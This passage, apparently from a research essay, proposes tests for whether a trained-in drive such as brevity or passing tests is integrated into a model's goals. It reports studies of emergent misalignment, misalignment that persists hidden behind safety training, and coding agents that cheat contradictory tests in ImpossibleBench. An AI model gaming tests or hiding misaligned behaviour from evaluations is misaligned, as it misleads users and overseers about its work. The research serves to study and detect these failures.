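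To compare the narrow solution with the general one, an investigator first has to force the model to learn the narrow one, for example by rewarding short recipes while penalising any change in how the assistant answers other requests. The investigator can then measure each solution's efficiency by the size of the parameter change it needs to reach the same fit on the recipes, and its stability by how well it survives small random changes to the parameters. The investigator can also remove the penalty and continue training on recipes. If brevity then spreads to tax forms and travel advice, only the penalty was keeping the solution narrow.

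A general solution that is both more efficient and more stable would show that brevity in recipes is closely linked to brevity elsewhere in the network. But putting less effort into everything may just be an easy change to make, because one existing component influences the length of all answers. The comparison therefore measures how separable an objective is, not whether it serves a purpose.

### A character or a resemblance

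Several groups have explained emergent misalignment by looking for a persona represented inside the model. Miles Wang and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to compare models before and after the training that caused the misalignment, and found features they called misaligned personas. One of these, a toxic persona, best predicted emergent misalignment, and the researchers could control the misbehaviour by changing the features' activity. In the same year, Runjin Chen and colleagues built persona vectors by contrasting a model's activations when it was told to be evil with its activations when it was told to be kind. Narrow fine-tuning shifted models' activations along such vectors.

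On this account, a model that learns to write insecure code becomes more like a character who would write it, and takes on that character's other habits. Inoculation would work because cheating on request is weak evidence of someone's character. If so, spread may show only what sort of speaker the model has inferred from its training, not whether one of its objectives serves the others.

A model can even make such an inference without any training. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026), researchers put eight pieces of bad financial advice in a model's prompt. About 32% of the model's scored answers to other questions were misaligned when the advice appeared as examples of the assistant's replies, compared with fewer than 1% when the same words appeared as documents. Bad advice about sports gave almost the same result. The bad behaviour spread even though no parameters had changed and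 so no new objective had entered the model.

Jose and Stastny produced a spread that is just as hard to explain by usefulness to another goal. They fine-tuned a model on documents that described reward hackers as consequentialists, who judge actions by their results. After the model learned to cheat at coding, it gave many more consequentialist answers to ethical questions. Neither the documents nor the cheating had this effect alone. Cheating doesn't require a theory of ethics, so the model linked the two traits only because it had read that they go together. The goblin metaphors in OpenAI's models also appeared outside the personality that had been rewarded for them, with no sign that they were useful there.

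One reply is that a persona can be a component. If brevity belongs to a persona whose goals also include accuracy, and which drops brevity when accuracy requires it, brevity is integrated within that persona. The investigator still has to ask whether the assistant shows that persona's goals across contexts, which is a different question from why the behaviour spread.

Li and colleagues reply more directly that the spread doesn't look like a change of character. They measured how far each of 822 user prompts was from the bad training data in the model's activations before any bad training. Prompts closer to the data got worse answers from the trained model. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between distance and badness averaged −0.73. The researchers picked the best layer in each case, which makes the correlation look stronger, but many other layers showed the pattern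 too. When they instead told a model to play an evil persona, distance had no such effect.

They also rewrote training sets from advice into code, or from code into advice, while keeping the content, and emergent misalignment fell by about half on average. Models trained on medical advice had misalignment directions similar to those of models trained on financial advice, but almost unrelated to those of models trained on insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) adds that components shared by two models needn't have the same function in both.

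These findings weaken the idea of a single evil character, but not the rest of the objection. If behaviour changes wherever a prompt resembles the training data, then spread may show only shared representations. An investigator can control for this by choosing two sets of requests that are equally similar to the data used to train brevity. Only in the first set would short answers help with another of the assistant's goals, such as being understood in an emergency. Brevity should spread equally to both sets if the spread depends only on resemblance, but mainly to the first if brevity is integrated into the assistant's goals.

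### Taking an objective out

A developer who has trained an objective into a model can also try to train it out. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The models could then pass the usual tests, but they still gave misaligned answers when a request contained cues from the original training, such as an instruction to format the answer as a Python string.

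Mixing good data with bad had a similar effect. When insecure code made up 20% of GPT-4o's fine-tuning data, fewer than 0.4% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but 22.3% were misaligned when the prompt resembled the coding tasks. An objective that seems to be gone may therefore still be present in some contexts. The investigator would have to retest the brief assistant on recipes, forms and code, using the wording of the original training.

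Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, distinguish hiding a behaviour from deleting it. Their method trains a new token to stand for the bad behaviour, uses it as the inoculation prompt, and then removes the token so that users can't type it. In one test on Qwen, an ordinary English inoculation prompt brought back misalignment in 32% of answers after a standard version of inoculation prompting, and in 0.1% after theirs. But the behaviour was still there, and automated searches that could use the model's parameters found strange prompts that recovered much of it in two of the three models.

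They compared this with gradient routing, which sends what a model learns from flagged examples into separate parameters and then deletes those parameters. Gradient routing removed more of the bad behaviour but sometimes reduced performance more. In one task, the training solutions wrote the expected test answers straight into the program. After gradient routing, Gemma did this on 2.3% of problems, but it wrote correct code on 32%, compared with 67% after standard inoculation.

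This could mean either that the bad habit and the good skill depended on each other, or that the method put some of the useful learning into the parameters it later deleted. As with steering, comparing several methods would help to tell which.

### Letting it return

If an objective returns quickly after training seemed to remove it, it may never have been gone. This is worth checking because, in Jain and colleagues' work on wrappers, brief retraining restored abilities that fine-tuning had seemed to delete.

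*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong et al., 2026) describes a version of this check in which a model was trained alternately on risky and safe financial advice. As few as 40 safe examples sharply reduced the misalignment caused by the risky advice, and the model then stayed aligned through another round of risky training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and they could misalign the model again.

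Answer length was unrelated to the question being studied, but it produced most of the effect. A study of brevity would be especially prone to this mistake because complete answers are usually longer than incomplete ones. An assistant could learn to write more words without learning to include the missing steps.

In some of Golechha and colleagues' long runs, a model learned to cheat, lost nearly all its reward, and then learned to cheat again, more robustly than before. They don't know why. The environment kept rewarding cheating, so the relearning doesn't show that anything else in the model supported cheating.

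### A training test for brevity

These experiments provide most of what a training test of integration needs. An investigator could start with several copies of one assistant and train two groups to give short answers. The first group trains on conversations where users are in a hurry and short answers help them. The second trains on conversations where users need full answers, but short ones are still rewarded. A third group trains on the same requests with no reward based on length, and a fourth has an irrelevant fixed sentence in its prompts, to measure the effect of a change in wording alone.

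The investigator then has to match how strongly brevity dominates in the two brief groups. Both should favour it in, say, 80% of conflicts on new requests, without any of the training prompts. A rate below 100% leaves room to see differences in strength, which the investigator can look for by gradually strengthening the case for a full answer. The matching should use conflicts with moderate and equal stakes, because if the first group gives way sooner when users need more, that is a result rather than a failure of matching.

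The next step is to measure the collateral change, and a single score would do this poorly. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measures eight kinds of behaviour separately, compares each with the original model and with a model trained on harmless data, and tests ability apart from behaviour. It finds that models with similar overall rates can have changed in very different ways. When the subobjective is brevity, the behaviours measured might include checking facts, warning about dangers, testing code and admitting that an answer is incomplete. If the second group stops admitting omissions, its other behaviour has changed to protect brevity. If the first group gets better at choosing which facts matter most, its other abilities have changed to make brevity useful.

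The last stage is to train brevity out of both groups, using answers that contain the missing steps, and to penalise changes elsewhere. The investigator checks that brevity is gone under the original wording as well, then trains it back in and counts the examples needed:

savings = 1 − (examples to relearn ÷ examples that an untrained copy needs).

If an untrained copy needs 1,000 short answers to reach the target and a treated copy needs 200, the savings are 0.8. High savings show that something survived the removal, but it could be a leftover habit or a useful skill.

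A second kind of retraining could tell these apart by rewarding the assistant only for how well its answers serve users, and never for their length. If short answers return where users are in a hurry but not where they need every step, the assistant's other goals are enough to bring brevity back. If they return everywhere, or only when the training rewards shortness directly, the assistant has a drive toward brevity that those goals don't control. The reward would have to be accurate, because a judge with a slight preference for short answers would train the old habit again.

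These results apply to brevity that the investigator trained into the assistant. If the brevity arose in ordinary training, the investigator can run only the removal and relearning stages, unless the developer has kept earlier versions of the model. With those versions, the investigator could repeat the original training with and without the rewards for short answers and compare what else changed.

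## Combining the tests and avoiding false verdicts

Every test of integration can mislead. A system may misunderstand a devaluation, silently compensate for an ablation, or repeat descriptions of itself that it learned in training. Investigators can still reach a reasonable verdict if they combine tests that fail for different reasons and decide in advance what each result would mean.

### From a suspicion to a verdict

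The investigator first names the subobjective and the goals they will judge it against. For a coding agent, a language model that edits and runs programs, the subobjective might be to make a project's automated tests pass. The other goals might be to write what the user asked for, keep the rest of the program working and report problems. The agent should show each of these other goals in tasks that have no automated tests, so that the investigator isn't judging the subobjective against itself.

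The next step is to test whether the subobjective is dominant by putting it in conflict with those goals. If they usually override it, it isn't dominant, so there is no need to ask whether it is dominant without being integrated.

The investigator then chooses a criterion before seeing the results, usually service if the aim is to predict behaviour. Service and endorsement can disagree, so choosing between them afterwards would in effect be choosing the verdict.

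For the same reason, the investigator writes down what to expect from each test if the subobjective is integrated, merely dominant or captured. Under the service criterion, the predictions are roughly these:

| Test | Integrated | Merely dominant | Captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict with the other goals | Usually wins, but not when winning would defeat its purpose | Usually wins, even when winning defeats its purpose | Few conflicts appear, because the other goals have changed |
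| Devaluation | Stops | Continues | Stops if the outcome is worthless to the changed goals, but may continue if it is worthless only to the original ones |
| Amplification | The other goals still limit it | It overrides the other goals as it gets stronger | Little resists it, or only the changed goals do |
| Removal | Behaviour that relied on it gets worse | Little else gets worse, and the other goals win more often | Much gets worse, and the original goals may not return |
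| Self-report | Approval, for reasons that hold up | Disapproval, or approval for reasons that don't hold up | Approval, for reasons that fit the changed goals |
| Retraining that rewards only the other goals | Returns where it is useful | Stays away, or returns everywhere | Returns wherever the changed goals favour it |
| Comparison with an earlier version | The original goals survive and limit it | The original goals survive but lose | The original goals have gone or changed |

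These are tendencies, so one mismatch doesn't rule a case out.

The investigator should then run different kinds of tests. Ten devaluation prompts may all share a flaw, such as wording that the agent takes as an order. A prompt and a change to the model's activations are less likely to fail for the same reason. The final report should state the degree of integration and the goals, contexts and reasoning settings it applies to.

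### A coding agent that puts the tests first

Suppose an investigator gives a coding agent 100 tasks in which a test contradicts the user's written request. In 90 of them, the agent passes the test instead of following the request, so passing tests is clearly dominant. But the agent may have a good reason, because tests often specify what a user wants more precisely than a written request does. A careful programmer might trust the tests too.

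Real agents have behaved much like this one. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests in two collections of programming tasks so that no honest solution could pass. For example, a test might expect a function to return 3 when the description implied 2. They told the agents to follow the description over the tests, and counted every pass as cheating. When they altered one expected value per task, GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks from SWE-bench, which involve larger software projects, but only 2.9% of those from LiveCodeBench, which are mostly self-contained problems. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may behave differently, but a single dominance rate for "coding" would have hidden this large difference between settings.

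The contradictions also have to be real. Zhong and colleagues had a language model write the altered tests, then discarded any SWE-bench task that the original solution or an empty one could still pass. This removed 8.8% of the tasks with one altered value. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes a way to look for contradictions before an agent starts work. It treats the task description as reliable and the tests as suspect, and it backs up a finding of conflict with either a machine-checked proof or a run of a specification generated for the task. It can also return an inconclusive result, and an investigator should leave those tasks out of the count.

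An agent that can only pass or fail may also look more attached to passing than it is. Zhong and colleagues let agents flag a faulty task for a human and stop. On SWE-bench tasks with two contradictory tests, this option reduced cheating from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, another OpenAI model. It had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. The invented agent should have the same option, and we can assume it did.

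The investigator now devalues passing in a new set of 100 runs, where the user mentions that the tests are wrong because they date from an older version of the program. The agent can still pass them, but doing so no longer helps the user. If it passes them instead of fulfilling the request in only 15 runs, its sensitivity to devaluation is 0.75, which suggests that passing was a means of giving users what they wanted. If it still does so in 85 runs, its sensitivity is 0.05, which is too small to distinguish from zero with this many runs. The agent's drive to pass tests then looks merely dominant, provided a separate check shows that it understood the message.

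Zhong and colleagues found a similar split when they varied their instructions. On LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5 and o3 both cheated more than 85% of the time under loosely worded prompts. The strictest prompt instructed them to stop and explain any flawed tests, and not to shape their code to pass them. With that prompt, GPT-5's rate fell to 1%, but o3's only to 33%. Unlike the invented user, who says only that the tests are wrong, the strict prompt also forbids cheating. It therefore isn't a clean devaluation, because GPT-5 may just have been following an order.

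### Weighing the results

Suppose the investigator continues with the agent that dropped to 15, and initially thinks its drive to pass tests is equally likely to be integrated or merely dominant. They can combine the evidence using likelihood ratios. A result's likelihood ratio is its probability if the drive is integrated divided by its probability if the drive is merely dominant.

Yielding to devaluation has a likelihood ratio of 4, which would be right if, say, 80% of integrated subobjectives yielded and 20% of merely dominant ones did. A merely dominant subobjective might yield because the news about the tests happened to strengthen a rival goal.

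The investigator then uses steering to amplify the model's push towards passing tests, and the model still follows the request. This apparent restraint gets a ratio of only 2, because the steering may have been too weak to overcome the model's other goals even if nothing regulated the push.

Finally, the investigator shows the agent some of its 90 original wins, and it disowns them, saying that it should have followed the request. This has a ratio of 1/3, so it counts against integration. Starting from even odds,

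odds of integration = 1 × 4 × 2 × 1/3 = 8/3,

which is a probability of 8/11, or about 73%.

Talbert (2009), in *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame*, gives a reason to be cautious about counting disowning for more. He imagines neglecting an obligation for an enjoyable but trivial pastime while disapproving of the pastime's pull. His disapproval is sincere, but it doesn't show that an outside force overpowered him. Talbert is writing about blame, but a coding agent that regrets what it did may likewise have followed the tests for its own reasons. If training also taught the agent to apologise whenever anyone questions its work, the ratio for disowning would be close to 1, and the probability of integration would be about 89%.

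Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the results are independent once we know whether the subobjective is integrated, which may not be true. The agent may have learned to treat any remark that tests are wrong as an order to ignore them. If the investigator used the same remark in the steering test, this habit would explain both the yielding and the restraint, and the restraint would add no evidence. Counting only the devaluation and the disowning gives odds of 4 × 1/3 = 4/3, or about 57%. To find out which figure is closer, the investigator could repeat the steering test without the remark and let the agent discover from the project's records that the tests are out of date.

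The starting estimate also affects the conclusion. An investigator who had given integration a 25% chance would end at 47% even after counting all three results. For the agent that still passed the tests in 85 runs, failing to yield would have a ratio of 20% to 80%, or 1/4. That result alone would lower an even chance of integration to 20%.

All these ratios are invented. Better ones could come from running the tests on models that developers have deliberately trained to have either a useful subobjective or a useless but equally dominant one. If the subobjective yielded to devaluation in 16 of 20 models with the useful kind and 4 of 20 with the useless kind, the estimated ratio would be 4. But that ratio might not apply to subobjectives that arose by accident.

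A 73% probability that a subobjective is integrated is different from the subobjective being 73% integrated. An investigator might be almost certain that the agent sets the tests aside in small scripts but rarely in large projects. More runs could increase that certainty, but they wouldn't make the agent's drive to pass tests any better regulated.

### When nothing is left to object

The calculation so far has left out capture. Suppose the investigator gives capture a 10% chance and divides the rest equally between integration and mere dominance. Suppose the tests favour integration over mere dominance by 8 to 1 overall, and a captured subobjective would produce the same results as an integrated one. The probability of integration rises from 45% to about 74%, but the probability of capture also rises, from 10% to about 16%. More tests of this sort would make mere dominance less likely but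 would not help separate integration from capture.

A coding agent could reach this state gradually. If training rewards passing tests consistently enough, the agent may come to interpret every request as a request to pass tests. When the wording of a request differs from what a test checks, the agent no longer treats this as a conflict, so it doesn't mention one. It approves of its work, and removing the drive to pass tests leaves it unable to tell when a task is finished.

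Devaluation can also fail when the subobjective has already shaped the goals it is judged against. Suppose an investigator infers from the agent's current behaviour that it aims to deliver a clean test report. The investigator then devalues passing the tests by telling the agent that nobody will read the report, and the agent stops. This looks like integration, and by the standard of the agent's present goals it is. Telling the agent that the tests are wrong might still expose the problem, because this appeals to the user's request rather than to the agent's altered understanding of it.

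Philosophers have examined similar cases when debating whether people are responsible for what others have manipulated them into doing. Matheson (2018), in *Towards a structural ownership condition on moral responsibility*, proposes that a mental state belongs to someone only if it is part of, or partly grounded in, a coherent set of their psychological states. To judge coherence, he imagines an ideal narrator with full access to the person's mind, who must be able to explain an action through both its motive and the person's wider character, memories and plans.

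One of his examples is Larry, who volunteers at a hypnotist's show. The hypnotist implants a few mental states that make Larry rob a bank the next day, including a desire to act on his desire to rob it. Larry therefore endorses the desire that moves him. But nothing else in his character, memories or plans leads to the robbery, so the narrator can only say that Larry wanted to do it and wanted to want to. An investigator should be able to detect such a component because the rest of the system is unchanged.

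The philosopher Alfred Mele's example of Beth is a harder case. Psychologists erase the values of Beth, an exceptionally sweet woman, while she sleeps and give her those of a serial killer, but she keeps her memories. She wakes wanting to kill a neighbour, finds that the desire fits her values perfectly, and kills him. Matheson thinks her memories still reveal the change, because a lifetime of kindness can't explain her new values. But if the psychologists also gave her false memories of a suitably vicious past, the narrator's story would make sense. Matheson sees no good reason to deny that she would then be responsible, although on his view she would no longer be the same person.

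In a trained network, the counterpart of Beth's memories would be traces of the original goals that no longer control behaviour. For example, some features might still activate when a test contradicts a request, even though the agent now ignores the contradiction. An investigator could remove the drive to pass tests and see whether the agent starts following requests again, much as Jain and colleagues recovered an ability that fine-tuning had seemed to delete. The investigator could also measure how quickly the agent relearns to follow requests, although slow relearning could mean either that training destroyed the goal or that the agent never had it.

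If a subobjective takes over a system completely, "integrated" may not be the right word for it. Matheson mentions a being whose only desire is to turn on radios. He calls it noncoherent because it has too few mental states to be coherent or incoherent. If training left a coding agent with no aim except to pass tests, the agent would have no other aims to conflict with that one, but also none for it to be integrated with.

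### Whether history should count

If the traces are gone, an investigator can detect capture only by finding out how the system developed. This raises the question of whether that history is part of what makes a subobjective integrated, or only evidence of whether it is integrated.

Frankfurt, quoted by Mele (2025) in *Moral Responsibility*, thought that if someone is wholeheartedly behind a desire and it is well enough integrated into the rest of their mind, "it really does not matter how he got that way". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) groups this view with others that make self-government depend on harmony among a person's present attitudes. On other accounts, self-government requires the ability to question one's own attitudes, so someone whose education removed that ability is really governed by their "programmers".

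Mele thinks history can matter. He proposes that someone isn't responsible for an action if four things are true. For years, their values ruled out even wanting to do it. They were responsible for having those values. Recent manipulation they didn't consent to then suddenly and radically changed the values so that the action appealed to them. And nothing remains of the old values that could have led them to do otherwise. That last condition comes close to describing capture.

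Mele's proposal requires only that an agent lack a certain kind of history. He is wary of requiring a positive history because of imaginary "instant agents", who come into existence with a full set of beliefs and values. If such an agent is possible, it might be responsible for its first action. The same caution makes sense for AI systems, since a newly trained model may have excellent reasons for what it does without having done anything before.

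But the proposal doesn't transfer easily. A network isn't responsible for its original values in any obvious sense, because developers chose the training that produced them. If we drop that condition, ordinary fine-tuning might meet the others, since it can change a model's values quickly and without consent. Every value a developer added would then be foreign. *Artificial Persons* (2026) considers a similar objection, that AI systems can't have rational autonomy (roughly, the ability to decide for oneself what to value) because training must predispose a language model towards certain values. The paper replies that this standard would be too demanding for humans as well.

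Talbert denies that history matters directly, even in Beth's case. He argues that if she maliciously hurts someone after the manipulation, her action expresses real ill will, regardless of where that ill will came from, and her victim can reasonably blame her for it.

Talbert's side of the argument is more useful for predicting behaviour. Two coding agents with identical parameters will respond the same way to the same prompts, apart from random variation in word choice, whatever their training histories. So a criterion for predicting behaviour can't include history. History is still important evidence, because an investigator never knows everything about a system's present state, and a record of what training rewarded can suggest which conflicts to test.

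A developer may instead want to know whether the goals they intended for the agent have survived, in which case the agent's history matters directly. The simplest solution is to report two verdicts, one against the agent's present goals and one against those of an earlier version. For a captured agent, the first might be "integrated" and the second "not integrated", and both would be correct.

The earlier goals don't automatically deserve priority. Suppose training made a flattering assistant so honest that no tendency to flatter remains. Honesty has overwritten the tendency that opposed it, but that is no reason to restore the flattery. The investigator can check whether the earlier version's other goals favoured the change. If it already aimed to give accurate information, honesty served that aim, which flattery had obstructed. The investigator could also describe the change to the earlier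 version and ask for its assessment. This is still a self-report, but the component under suspicion has had less chance to shape it.

### Compromise or takeover

A system may lack internal conflict because its components have reached a compromise or because one of them has taken over. *Shard Theory*, an online overview of the theory, allows for both. It suggests that large, intelligent shards bargain with each other, and that with perfect bargaining they would act much as if they had one blended set of goals. It also suggests that shards can act in advance to prevent a takeover. On this account, most people avoid heroin because their other values foresee what a powerful drug shard would do and steer away from it "while they still have a veto". Where bargaining works less well, a coalition of shards may keep someone away from bars, but an alcoholic shard may still take over when a drink appears.

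The overview presents this as a research programme that will probably not work out, and a drive to pass tests may be too simple to bargain at all. The overview also predicts that shards capable of planning will work around simpler ones when their aims conflict. The idea of a veto is still useful, because a model's components have little control over its training. A coding agent could avoid strengthening its drive to pass tests only by not trying the tricks that earn the reward. Once a trick succeeds, the training algorithm strengthens whatever produced it, and the agent's other goals can no longer prevent this.

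An investigator with versions of the agent saved during training could look for the difference by giving each version the same conflicts between tests and requests. After a compromise, the agent should still follow the request in some recognisable kind of case, such as when a test is plainly out of date. In a takeover, it should follow the request less and less often in every kind of case, until it stops even mentioning the contradictions. The investigator should include cases with strong cues, such as a prominent report of failed tests, because a compromise that holds without them may be like the drinker's.

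### New objectives that fit

An investigator who worries about capture may make the opposite mistake and treat a useful new objective as foreign. Mele describes Phil, a kind man who has long believed, on philosophical grounds, that nobody deserves praise or blame. One night, surgery gives him the opposite belief. The next morning he helps build a house for charity, as he often does, and for once thinks he deserves some credit. The belief is new and came from outside, but Mele expects few readers would deny Phil responsibility for his good deed. Unlike Beth's new values, Phil's new belief leaves the rest of his character intact.

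Soon after a developer trains the coding agent to check its programs for security flaws, the habit may look separate from the agent's other goals. Removing it does little damage because nothing has had time to depend on it, and the agent may describe it as a rule it has to follow. But those other goals already regulate the habit if the agent checks programs that will handle people's passwords and skips the check for a throwaway script.

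Tests based on removal, relearning and spread to other tasks partly measure how established a habit is, so they are biased against new objectives. Devaluation and amplification tests depend less on the objective's age. When the two kinds of test disagree about a new objective, the investigator should give more weight to devaluation and amplification, and repeat the other tests after further training.

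An objective triggered from outside may still be the agent's own. Matheson contrasts Larry with Harry, who regularly robs banks. The hypnotist makes Harry's existing reasons for robbing a particular bank more vivid, without implanting anything, and Harry robs it. Matheson thinks this robbery is Harry's own. Similarly, a prompt may bring out an objective that was already part of how the agent works. To check, the investigator can try several unrelated prompts that give the agent the same reason to act. If a reminder that strangers will use the program leads to a security check as reliably as the developer's original wording does, the agent is responding to the reason and not just to a familiar phrase.
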